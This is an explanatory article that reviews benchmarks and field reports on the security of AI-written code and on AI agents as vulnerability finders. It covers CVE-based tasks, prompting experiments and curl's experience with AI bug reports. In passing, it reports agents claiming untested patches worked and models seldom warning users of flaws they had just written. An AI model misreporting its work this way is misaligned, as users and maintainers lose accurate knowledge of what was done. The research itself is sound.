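The agent gets a specification that describes what the missing code must do but doesn't mention security. It can build and run the project, but it has no internet access and cannot see the tests used to evaluate its code. A language model wrote the specifications from the vulnerable code without seeing the fix, so that it could not reveal it. In a separate run, the same model received the fix and rewrote any clause that revealed it or required the vulnerability. The five experts then checked every clause.

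Each task has two hidden sets of tests, with an average of 11 functional tests and 7 security tests. The security tests attack the running program. Many of the tests that came with the CVE collection had only searched the source code for certain words, so a vulnerable program could pass if it contained the right comment. Wu and colleagues replaced them and checked the new ones on versions whose results they knew in advance:

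| Version of the program | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable original | Must pass | Must fail |
| Repaired version | Must pass | Must pass |
| Version with the code still missing | Must fail | Must fail |

They also pasted the lines of the repair into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that it still failed the security tests.

The vulnerable original code had to pass the functional tests, so the benchmark includes only vulnerabilities that those tests miss. It measures how often an agent avoids such vulnerabilities. It cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary tests catch vulnerabilities.

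### Three quarters of the working code was vulnerable

The joint pass rate is the share of tasks on which the code passes both sets of tests.

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Share of working code that was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
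| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

Together, the models produced 2,347 working solutions, and 1,773 of them (76 per cent) failed the security tests. Kimi-K3 wrote working code slightly more often than any other model, but its working code was the least secure.

The order at the top of the table means little, because Claude Fable 5 solved 113 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 111. The tasks come in groups of three that share a vulnerability. If a model tends to succeed or fail on all three together, the margin of error on a rate of 25 per cent is about 7 percentage points either way. Many of the researchers work for the company that makes Qwen3.8-Max, and the model also helped to write the tests and specifications, but its middling score doesn't suggest that this gave it an advantage.

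For 198 of the 450 tasks, at least one model wrote a program that worked and was secure. For the other 252, none did. Models could perhaps correct one another's mistakes, but the figure of 198 depends on using the tests to pick the best of six attempts at each task. A user with six working programs would still have to find out which, if any, were secure.

For a function task, the agent received about 250 lines of instructions on what the code had to do and none on what it had to prevent, so the gap between 91 and 25 per cent does not prove that security is harder to program than functionality. To compare the two fairly, a researcher would also have to leave some functional requirements out of the specification and then test for them.

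### Local checks and missing policies

The results varied greatly with the kind of weakness. These figures combine all six models:

| Weakness | Scenarios | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 89.4% | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 86.4% | 23.9% |
| Deserialisation | 7 | 96.8% | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% |
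| Input validation and limits | 16 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 89.7% | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 88.2% | 0.7% |

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch something the attacker cannot reach directly. The models' code avoided this vulnerability in 3 of 126 attempts and avoided exposing information in 1 of 144.

Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by whether a defence is part of careful coding or depends on a policy. A programmer who writes a loop carefully will check that it stays inside the buffer, even if she isn't thinking about attackers. But a policy determines which data a page may reveal, and here neither the specification nor the code stated that policy.

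One example is LocalAI, a program for running AI models, which lets users install a model by giving its address. If the address begins with "file://", the server reads the file from its own disk. The fix restricts these reads to the folder that holds the models. All six AI models left out this restriction, so in the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol's version, a user could read other files on the server, such as its list of accounts.

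Whether this was a coding error is debatable, because the specification required the agents to read the file. But its phrase "on the path where the read proceeds" was a hint that the program might sometimes have to refuse. A human programmer could have asked which files users were allowed to read, but the agents couldn't, because the researchers had switched off their tools for asking questions.

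The explanation does not fit every row. The rule against running untrusted text as code holds for almost any program, yet the models avoided code injection in only 4.9 per cent of attempts. They did much better at not using memory after its release, with a joint pass rate of 61 per cent, although reviewers in Chromium OS missed nearly all such flaws. The 61 per cent figure comes from only three scenarios, but the contrast suggests that a flaw can be hard to spot in finished code and still fairly easy to avoid while writing.

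### A settings file that creates objects

In one file task, the agent had to rebuild the part of a Java program that exports settings as a zip archive and imports them again. The archive holds files in YAML, a text format in which a setting might read "timeout: 30". A YAML file can also include a tag that specifies the class, or type of object, the program should create. By default, the parser in this project creates an object of any class named in the file. An attacker can upload a file that names Java's FileWriter class and make the server create a file of their choice. This weakness is called deserialisation of untrusted data.

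The secure version differs in one argument:

```
vulnerable:  new Yaml().load(text)
secure:      new Yaml(new SafeConstructor()).load(text)
```

Kimi-K3 used the vulnerable line, though it was otherwise thorough. It wrote a test program with 27 checks, found that its code would count the import of a corrupt archive as successful even though nothing was imported, fixed that and added six more checks. The code passed all 33 checks and then all 14 hidden functional tests. But none of the 33 checks used a hostile file, so they didn't expose the vulnerability, and all four attacks succeeded.

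Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same choice. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe constructor, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's code did not compile. More functional tests of the same kind would not have distinguished the secure programs from the vulnerable ones, because both import an ordinary archive correctly.

### Adding one sentence about security

Wu and colleagues ran four of the models again, adding to every task a one-sentence instruction to meet the functional requirements while "being secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

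| Model | Joint pass rate without the sentence | Joint pass rate with it | Change in functional pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

The sentence contains no technical information, so three of the models must already have been able to avoid many of these flaws. Human reviewers improved similarly when they were told to look for security issues. Functional test results barely worsened, but the tests would not detect a problem if the more cautious code also rejected legitimate requests that no test includes.

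Even when reminded to write secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol left 47 per cent of its working solutions vulnerable. For the three models that improved, the joint pass rate reached about 50 per cent on memory safety, path handling and deserialisation, but stayed very low on information exposure and server-side request forgery. A general security reminder does not specify an application's access rules, such as which records a clinic's patients may open.

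A second study found that reminding models about security had a much smaller effect. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report reran two older benchmarks, CyberSecEval and SusVibes, on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The security company Checkmarx paid for the work. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Checkmarx's statement that it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions. According to Checkmarx's summary, the models wrote working code 83 to 95 per cent of the time, and 24 to 36 per cent of that code was secure. A one-line reminder to follow best security practices added only 1 to 8 points.

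The two studies used different models and tasks, which may explain the difference. Models vary a lot, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain of one point shows. The wording may also matter, because "free of any plausible vulnerabilities" is a stricter requirement than "follow best practices". Running both sentences on the same tasks would be an easy way to check.

### Planning for attacks and reviewing afterwards

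Kabanov also tried having the agent write a threat model before it wrote any code. This roughly doubled the cost in tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge), and 43 to 49 per cent of the results were both working and secure. With a security review after the coding as well, the figure was 47 to 56 per cent. Checkmarx calls the threat-modelling result "cumulative". If that means a task counted as solved once any of the measures had solved it, a single run would do worse.

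Judging by the models' own figures, the starting point was between 20 and 34 per cent, so most of the gain came with the threat model, and the review added a few points. In a small check, setting the models to their maximum reasoning effort did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions.

A threat model did not guarantee that agents would implement a defence. In the failures Kabanov examined, agents had named the exact protection the program needed but left it out of the code.

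SusVibes itself tested a simpler form of planning. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built its 186 tasks from repaired vulnerabilities in Python projects, in much the same way as the larger benchmark. They gave agents a general security reminder in their main runs, so their results are not a measure of unprompted behaviour. They then tried two additions with Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, in an agent framework called SWE-agent:

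| Instructions | Working solutions | Working and secure solutions |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 (57.0%) | 22 (11.8%) |
| The agent first picks likely weaknesses from a list | 93 (50.0%) | 27 (14.5%) |
| The researchers name the weakness | 103 (55.4%) | 28 (15.1%) |

Even when the agent knew which type of flaw to avoid, it solved only six more tasks securely (calculated from the paper's percentages), a difference that could be due to chance. When it had to choose which types to avoid, it picked an average of seven per task and still often missed the relevant one.

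Knowing the name of a weakness may not be enough to see how it applies. In one task, an agent had to rebuild the function that checks a user's password in Django, a web framework. If an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a fake check so that the reply takes about as long as usual. The agent's version returned at once. It gave the right answer every time, but an attacker who timed the replies could work out which usernames existed.

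### Why other benchmarks give different rates

Results are rather different on benchmarks that do not start from old vulnerabilities. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave models 307 written descriptions of programs, with no existing code. The best model without an agent framework, GPT-5, had a joint pass rate of 14.8 per cent in Python and lower rates in C++ and JavaScript. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reached 24.3 per cent in Python with GPT-5.4.

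That is close to Claude Fable 5's 25.1 per cent, but it has another cause. Codex passed all the functional tests on 46.7 per cent of the Python tasks and all the security tests on 50.7 per cent. If the two results were unrelated, it would pass both on

0.467 × 0.507 ≈ 0.237,

or 23.7 per cent of the tasks, almost exactly the measured rate. On these tasks, then, security was not harder than functionality. Codex was mediocre at both, and few of its programs succeeded at both. The security figure may be too flattering, because a program that does not do its job can also give an attacker little to exploit.

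The reasons for failure differed more than the rates. Of 15 functional failures that Patir and colleagues examined, 14 had output in the wrong form, not a wrong calculation. In 9 of 10 security failures that involved checking input, the program checked the input, but the attack got around the check. The repair that deletes only the first "../" from a file name would belong in this group. A language model classified each attack as successful or unsuccessful using a record of the run. Its classifications mostly matched those made by people, though less closely for SQL and code injection, where there were only a few cases to compare.

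In BaxBench, agents write complete web applications, which testers then attack. In a small rerun, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) found that 51 of 73 working applications (70 per cent) withstood every attack when the agent had no security instructions. When the agent was given security requirements in one of two ways, 107 of 125 did (86 per cent). One of these ways was a prompt written to match the tests, so it shows roughly the most that instructions could achieve.

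| Study | What the agent started from | Share of working code that was secure |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Real projects with the vulnerable code removed | 18–28% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent | Real projects with a feature removed | 21% |
| Kabanov's rerun | Tasks from two older benchmarks | 24–36% |
| Patir and colleagues, Codex in Python | A written description | 52% |
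| *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, no instructions | A description of a web application | 70% |

The studies used different models, so the table does not isolate the effect of the tasks. But the results vary too widely for any one of them to represent the security of AI-written code in general.

When a benchmark's tasks are made from old repairs, the project may have changed for years between the introduction of a vulnerability and its repair. Each of the 105 tasks in *SecureVibeBench* (2025) starts from the version just before a person introduced the vulnerability, so the agent faces roughly the situation that the original programmer did. To confirm that they had the right version, the researchers ran an attack on it and on the versions that followed. They began with 4,993 vulnerabilities, and few passed such checks.

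### Copying flaws from the surrounding code

Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol had a joint pass rate of 20.0 per cent when it filled in functions and 30.7 per cent when it rebuilt large parts of a program. They suggest that the existing code around a gap leads an agent to reproduce the original flaw. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of existing code directly by changing that code while keeping the task the same.

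In the first experiment, agents wrote 96 new web applications. Some worked in an empty project, and others in a project with up to five finished applications that the new one did not need. The joint pass rate fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the existing applications had vulnerabilities of a kind that the new one could also have, and rose by 4.4 when they were secure. Unrelated vulnerabilities made little difference, so the agents seem to have copied particular patterns rather than a general standard of care.

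The second experiment used 20 gaps in real C and C++ projects, each at the site of a known memory error. Every project had code elsewhere that did a similar job. The researchers prepared two versions of each project, for example one where that code checked a length before using it and one where it did not.

The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts that withstood the attack fell from 91 per cent with the secure version nearby to 42 per cent with the insecure version. Across five models, the average fall was 35.4 percentage points and the smallest was 25. The effect was probably larger than in the first experiment because an agent has to read the surrounding code to fill a gap in it.

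These 20 tasks are not typical, because Sun and colleagues chose them on the basis that the project contained a close example to copy. An automatic search found such an example for only 253 of 804 candidates. The researchers also counted a solution as working if the project compiled, so some of the "secure" solutions may not have done what the task required.

Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. When the researchers told agents to follow the style of the existing code, a common request, the gap between the two versions widened to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to copy bugs, or a general security reminder, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol's code withstood every attack when the nearby code was secure, but only 68 per cent of them when it was insecure.

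Sun and colleagues then asked three of the models whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs. On average, the models identified the right flaw in 70 per cent of cases. Without being asked, the five models warned of the flaw in their closing messages to the user in between 0 and 12 per cent of cases.

This is good evidence that a separate review step is useful, but it is incomplete because the researchers asked the models only about code already known to be vulnerable. A model that reports a bug in everything would score 100 per cent if it named the right bug each time. In 76.5 per cent of cases, the models also explained their code by pointing to a similar place with a similar flaw. Explanations given afterwards may be plausible but wrong, so the difference between the two versions of each project is better evidence of copying.

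A team that finds a missing length check in one place should fix all similar code before it asks an agent to write more.

### A vendor's figures from a scanner

Veracode, which sells a static analysis tool, publishes the best-known figures of this kind. In its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), each model completes 80 functions, each from a comment describing what the function should do. There are five functions for each combination of a programming language and one of four weaknesses: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection and weak encryption. Veracode then scans the results with its own tool.

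Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56 per cent over more than 100 models. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68 per cent. These rates are more than twice the best joint pass rate in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, but they measure something else in three respects:

- All four weaknesses are well known, and none of them depends on a policy such as who may see which record.
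- A scanner can miss a real flaw or report safe code, whereas an attack that succeeds proves that the flaw is there. The average for Java was only 30 per cent, and some of that could be due to the scanner's rules for Java.
- Nobody tests whether the functions work. Veracode (2026) reports that nearly all the code had valid syntax, but a function that does nothing at all can have valid syntax and no vulnerabilities.

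Six of the 11 newest models passed only 50 to 53 per cent of these tasks, which suggests that most new models are no better at them than older ones. Veracode states that the average has not changed, but a few new models would hardly change an average over 100 models, so it is a poor measure of recent progress.

### From a benchmark to ordinary work

Wu and colleagues found vulnerabilities in three quarters of the working AI-written code they tested, but they chose each task because somebody had once made a security mistake at that spot. Most programming offers no opportunity for such a mistake. Suppose that one change in 50 does, and that an agent makes the mistake three times out of four. Then 1.5 per cent of its changes will introduce a vulnerability. Nobody has measured how often changes offer the opportunity, and without that number a benchmark cannot give a rate for everyday work.

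For the scenarios with CVE numbers, Wu and colleagues also chose the hardest cases in each language, ranking 536 candidates by program size and by how many files and lines the repair changed. Agents might do better on one-line repairs in small programs.

Models may also remember the original code, since most of the projects are public. The researchers examined 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the published code, including its vulnerability. In the C and C++ experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source in half of its attempts, but couldn't because it had no network access. A model that remembers the repaired version would instead have an advantage. Neither effect would occur with a company's private code.

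The 35 Java scenarios come from vulnerabilities in company code, so they allow a rough check on whether the models would score high on code they had never seen. Claude Fable 5 did better on them than overall, at 34 per cent against 25, while GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, at 16 per cent. The comparison is loose because the Java scenarios also have a different mix of weaknesses, but it gives no reason to think that scores on unseen code would be high.

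There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because the security tests for each scenario check for only one known vulnerability, and an agent may well introduce another that no test covers. The true share of secure solutions to these tasks is therefore probably lower than the joint pass rate.

None of these figures shows that agents write less secure code than people do. The researchers found the tasks through the original programmers' failures, so those programmers failed every task by definition and can't be fairly compared with the agents. People given only a functional specification may do badly too, judging by the students who stored passwords insecurely when nobody had mentioned security. The function tasks are short enough to test this. A few dozen professional developers could each write several of them from the same specifications, and researchers could run the same hidden tests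 on the results.

### AI-written changes in real projects

Records of real projects avoid artificially chosen tasks and include work by people. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from December 2024 to July 2025. Five coding agents made 33,596 of them, and people made the rest. He searched the lines added in 8,933 of the pull requests for text patterns that often signal a vulnerability, such as a password written into the code.

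He found at least one such pattern in 2.9 per cent of the agents' changes and 4.6 per cent of the human ones. Much of the difference came from passwords and other credentials, which appeared in 0.9 per cent of the agents' changes and 2.2 per cent of the human ones. The agents' rates varied widely, from 1.6 per cent for Cursor to 9.5 per cent for Claude Code. But Claude Code's typical change had 495 lines, compared with 52 for a person's, and a longer change has more places for a pattern to occur.

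This result looks much better for agents than the benchmark results do, but the search could detect only eight kinds of weakness, each by matching the wording of the code. It can't find a missing permission check this way because there is no wording to match. The clinic's record page would pass, as would all six programs that let users read files from LocalAI's server. The search may also flag code that is harmless.

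The comparison with people is also uneven. Kraishan took the human changes from 810 projects where agents had also worked, but those projects account for only 9,750 of the agents' changes. His figures for reversed changes cover 17,756 changes by Codex alone, so many of those must come from projects with no human changes in the sample. The tasks were not assigned at random either. If maintainers give agents small, well-defined jobs and work on the login system themselves, the human changes would contain more security flaws even if both were equally careful. Some of the people may also have used AI assistants.

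Within 90 days, projects reversed 11.5 per cent of the accepted changes written by humans, 6.1 per cent of those by Codex and 14.5 per cent of those by an agent called Devin. Projects usually reverse a change because someone has noticed a problem with it. A vulnerability that doesn't break any features is unlikely to be noticed in 90 days, so these figures reflect functional bugs more than security.

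## AI systems as vulnerability finders and reviewers

The models behind coding agents can also search for vulnerabilities, either in newly proposed changes or in large programs that have been in use for years. In early tests, models read code and judged whether it was vulnerable. Agents can now run the program to check suspected vulnerabilities, which makes their reports much more reliable for some kinds of flaw.

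### From a suspicion to a crash

A current finder is a coding agent with the program's source code, a compiler and a sanitizer. It works roughly like this:

```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    read some code and pick a suspicious place
    guess what is wrong              # "nothing checks this length"
    input = build_input(guess)
    result = run(program_with_sanitizer, input)
    if result.crashed: report(input, result)
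    else: revise the guess or look elsewhere
```

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GraphicsMagick, a program that converts images. An AI agent browsed the source code, found the function that reads MNG files (an animated image format) and looked for a way to make it run past the end of a buffer. It then built a very small MNG file that did so. Opening that file reproduces the error.

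Because vulnerable functions are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. If a report doesn't include an input file that crashes the program, a maintainer has to study the code to find out whether the flaw exists, which can take hours. An agent that reports only crashing inputs can guess wrong a hundred times for every success without anyone having to read the wrong guesses.

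A crash proves that the program broke a generic rule, but not that the flaw is a vulnerability. The agent may have called a library in a way its documentation forbids, or the input may come from a file that only the computer's owner can change. Requiring a crash also misses some real flaws, since an agent may correctly suspect a race condition but never get the timing right to trigger it.

Unstated policies are harder to confirm. An agent could log in to the clinic's website as one patient and receive another patient's record, but someone at the clinic would have to confirm that this is forbidden. Shi and colleagues restrict their benchmark to memory errors in C and C++, partly because sanitizers do not detect logic bugs, injection flaws or web security problems, which need other oracles.

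### Two tests from 2024

An older kind of test has a model classify a single function as vulnerable or not. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, found that the labels in popular datasets were often wrong. In BigVul, only a quarter of the functions labelled vulnerable were actually vulnerable, because its makers had marked every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable. One model's F1 score, which reflects both missed flaws and false alarms, was 68 per cent on BigVul but 3 per cent on PrimeVul, a cleaner dataset that Ding and colleagues built.

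PrimeVul also contains pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. A model that merely reacts to dangerous-looking code will give the same answer for both. Ding and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step about each function:

| Answers for a pair | GPT-4 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 12.9% | 22.7% |
| Called both vulnerable | 54.3% | 26.2% |
| Called both safe | 24.5% | 26.4% |
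| Both wrong | 8.3% | 24.7% |

GPT-4 flagged 67 per cent of the vulnerable functions and 63 per cent of the repaired ones, so its flags were almost no help in telling the two apart. The comparison with guessing makes it look slightly worse than it was. A guesser gives different answers for the two functions in a pair about half the time, and so gets many pairs right by luck. GPT-4 gave different answers less often, but when it did, it correctly identified the vulnerable function in 61 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

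The task may also have been unfair. Ding and colleagues point out that whether a function is vulnerable generally depends on other parts of the system, such as code that has already checked the input, so even a person might be unable to tell from the function alone. Researchers still use the pairs. For example, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses them to study how AI auditors treat warnings from static analysis tools, and *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) uses them to compare detectors that look up known vulnerabilities.

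McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested models as code reviewers. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, then reviewed it. Both models caught substantially more of the bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

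The contractors were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug they chose in at least one of three attempts, which put the models at a disadvantage. But McAleese and colleagues believe that some people could outperform the models. They attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to short reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries.

CriticGPT reviewed a function that ChatGPT had written to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked that the path began with the folder's name, and CriticGPT warned that a folder with a similar name would pass. The archive repair without its final slash had the same weakness.

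The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, more often in longer reviews. Contractors who edited a critic's review caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They used their judgement to remove false reports, which an AI vulnerability finder can now do for memory errors by running the program.

### Confirming known flaws and finding unknown ones

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) measures how well AI agents can build an input that triggers a vulnerability. It contains 1,507 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz found in 188 projects. In the main test, the agent receives the code and a description of the flaw, with details such as its type, cause and approximate location. The agent succeeds if its input crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one, because an input that crashes both has probably triggered a different flaw.

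The best agent in that study, which used GPT-5, succeeded in 22.0 per cent of cases. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 84.5 per cent and Claude Mythos 5 had reached 83.8 per cent, according to a scoreboard published by the security company TrendAI. TrendAI claims a score more than 12 points higher for its own product and credits the system around the model. About 30 per cent of that system's proofs used no language model. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the competing company depthfirst, argues that the difference between 90 and 95 per cent may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real ability.

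Shi and colleagues withheld the description of the flaw in their newer benchmark, because an agent that has been told roughly where a flaw is doesn't have to detect it. The benchmark has 920 flaws in 139 projects. The agent gets a whole program, with a median of 613,000 lines, and has to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it without breaking the project's own tests. Most runs had a limit of 90 minutes and $10. For comparison, the researchers also ran a version in which the agent receives the crash and only has to write the repair.

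| Model | Repaired the flaw when given the crash | Found and repaired any flaw | Also repaired the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |

These models are older than those at the top of TrendAI's scoreboard, so current ones would probably do better. The gap between the last two columns should last longer than the scores themselves. GPT-5.4 found a flaw in two programs out of three, but only about a third of those successes included a repair that also removed the flaw the researchers had in mind. An attacker can use any flaw, so the first figure is the relevant one for attack. The second is more useful to a defender who wants to know whether the agent would have caught a particular flaw, although the agents could stop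 after one success and might have found more if asked to continue.

The programs are old versions, so many also contain flaws that people have since fixed, which makes it easier to find one. Models may also remember published flaws from their training. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended (19.4 and 18.8 per cent). GPT-5.2 did better on the older flaws (21.7 per cent against 13.0). That difference could be due to chance, but memory could also have helped.

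A repair that counts as successful in this benchmark may still be poor. Some agents added a check where the program crashed without fixing the underlying mistake. In failed attempts, agents sometimes claimed that a patch worked without testing it, so an agent's own report is not enough to confirm a repair.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public contest between AI vulnerability finders was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. Entrants built systems to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source C and Java projects. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company whose system came second, the rules prohibited human help during the contest. Teams scored points by finding flaws, proving they existed and patching them correctly. The organisers had planted flaws in the code so that they knew what there was to find.

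DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems in the August 2025 final together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent). DARPA's results page gives higher rates, 86 and 68 per cent. Those would fit 54 and 43 flaws out of 63, so DARPA may have removed seven flaws from the total. The page also describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but 43 out of 54 would be 80 per cent.

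The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java and 6 in C. They produced patches for 11, all in Java, and three of those patches came without a proof that the flaw existed. The trade publication MeriTalk calls the 11 patches viable, but a flaw is not fixed until a project's maintainers accept the patch. The detection rate for real flaws is unknown because nobody knows how many the systems missed.

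The final round cost $359,000 in computing and language-model fees, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 planted and real flaws. DARPA's figure of about $152 is much lower because it is the cost per successful task, which could be one team's proof or patch.

### What curl's developers received

Announcements of vulnerabilities found by AI usually count the flaws that the finder considers real. The developers of curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over networks, give a clearer picture because they publish their verdicts on the reports they receive.

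At first, most of the AI-generated reports were a nuisance. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, asked submitters to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. LWN reports that he also tried bans and public shaming, but people could open new accounts. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) quotes a statement that the project received seven reports within sixteen hours in January 2026, and that some described genuine bugs but none described a vulnerability. However, *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes an article saying that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

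The curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports on 1 February, and by April the worthless ones had largely disappeared (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). According to daily.dev's summary of the post, 15 to 16 per cent of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, even though nearly all showed signs of AI help. In a poll, people from dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same trend. Better models may explain the improvement, but so may the end of the payments, since people no longer had a reason to submit whatever a chatbot produced.

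Many of the remaining reports described functional bugs. According to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026, one of that week's seven reports was a vulnerability, and others often turned out to be "just bugs" or unclear documentation. Even people who know the program can find the distinction difficult. The 18 April issue describes a vulnerability that the developers confirmed and then decided was only a bug.

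AI laboratories were involved in three searches of curl in 2026. The table also includes the flaws that agents found in other projects:

| Search | Claimed | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' agents, many projects | 34 | 4 received CVE numbers | 10 |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, real flaws | 18 | Disclosure still under way | 11 patches submitted |
| Anthropic's Mythos on curl, spring 2026 | 5 | 1 | Patch due in late June |
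| Trail of Bits with OpenAI on curl, June 2026 | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 by 12 June | — |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner on curl, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 30 of 41 genuine bugs and vulnerabilities addressed |

The Mythos scan attracted the most attention. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic had considered the model so dangerous that it began an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. When Stenberg's promised access did not arrive, someone else offered to run the scan for him. His post about the result, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), begins by stressing that the scan found one vulnerability. He concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing", as quoted on bubbles.town.

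One AI scan with a short list of findings did not prove that curl's code was nearly free of flaws. According to the newsletter of 12 June, curl then had 18 vulnerabilities waiting to be announced with its next release, although some may have been known before the scan or introduced after it. This is evidence against another interpretation of the scan, reported in OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*, that curl is so well tested that little was left to find.

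Reports from Anthropic's later service, OSS Scanner, included inputs or programs to reproduce the problem, so they provide the best test of what executable confirmation achieves. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the developers confirmed 5 of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided that 3 were not bugs. In the remaining case, the proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability claimed in the report.

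Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 (91 per cent) described a real flaw in the program, including 5 (11 per cent) that described a vulnerability. Of all the reports curl received earlier in the year, about 43 per cent were ordinary bugs and 15 or 16 per cent were vulnerabilities. About four in ten were neither, compared with fewer than one in ten of the scanner's. Confirmation seems to have removed most of the false reports, but it could not show which real flaws an attacker could use. The developers had also recently raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so more of the scanner's reports might have counted as vulnerabilities in the spring.

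Stenberg remarks that AI systems tend to report problems that no user has ever run into. That gives users a reason to care less about these problems, but it is also what one would expect of flaws that ordinary use does not reveal. He also complains that the reports are far too long. Some of the scanner's suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to work out the fix.

By November 2026, curl's developers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. stack.watch's *Curl Haxx Curl* lists 69 published in 2026, compared with 9 in all of 2025. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of the 81. If nearly all the reports still involved AI help, people working with AI systems are finding many flaws unrelated to memory safety. curl may be an easier case than the clinic, because its unusually thorough documentation gives reviewers something to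 compare the code with, and its developers rule on every report.

Valuable reports take more work to handle than worthless ones. *26th May 2026* (2026) quotes a post by Stenberg saying that curl was receiving more than one report a day in May, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was working more than ever, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. After the 45 reports in November, which the developers considered mostly trivial, he suggested that curl might leave the scanning programme if the findings did not become more serious.

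### Do AI reviewers miss what people miss?

Many human reviewers of the holiday program found the functional bug but overlooked the negative-quantity vulnerability. A fair test of whether models have the same gap would score an AI reviewer separately on functional bugs and vulnerabilities of similar difficulty. The two best-known experiments don't allow this comparison, because the main result from McAleese and colleagues combines all the inserted bugs and CyberGym contains only vulnerabilities.

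Experiments by Sun and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the gap exists. Their coding agents seldom mentioned a memory error they had just written, but three of the models usually identified it when the researchers asked whether the code contained any bugs. Human reviewers likewise noticed far more security issues when told to look for them. However, the researchers asked the models about bugs of any kind, without mentioning security, and the agents may not have been reviewing their code at all until then.

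Many people have noticed a bug without considering that an attacker could use it. A model told to look for vulnerabilities can make the opposite mistake and treat a bug as exploitable when it isn't. Anthropic's scanner classified its findings in curl as 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs, but the developers reclassified 36 of the 45 as ordinary bugs.

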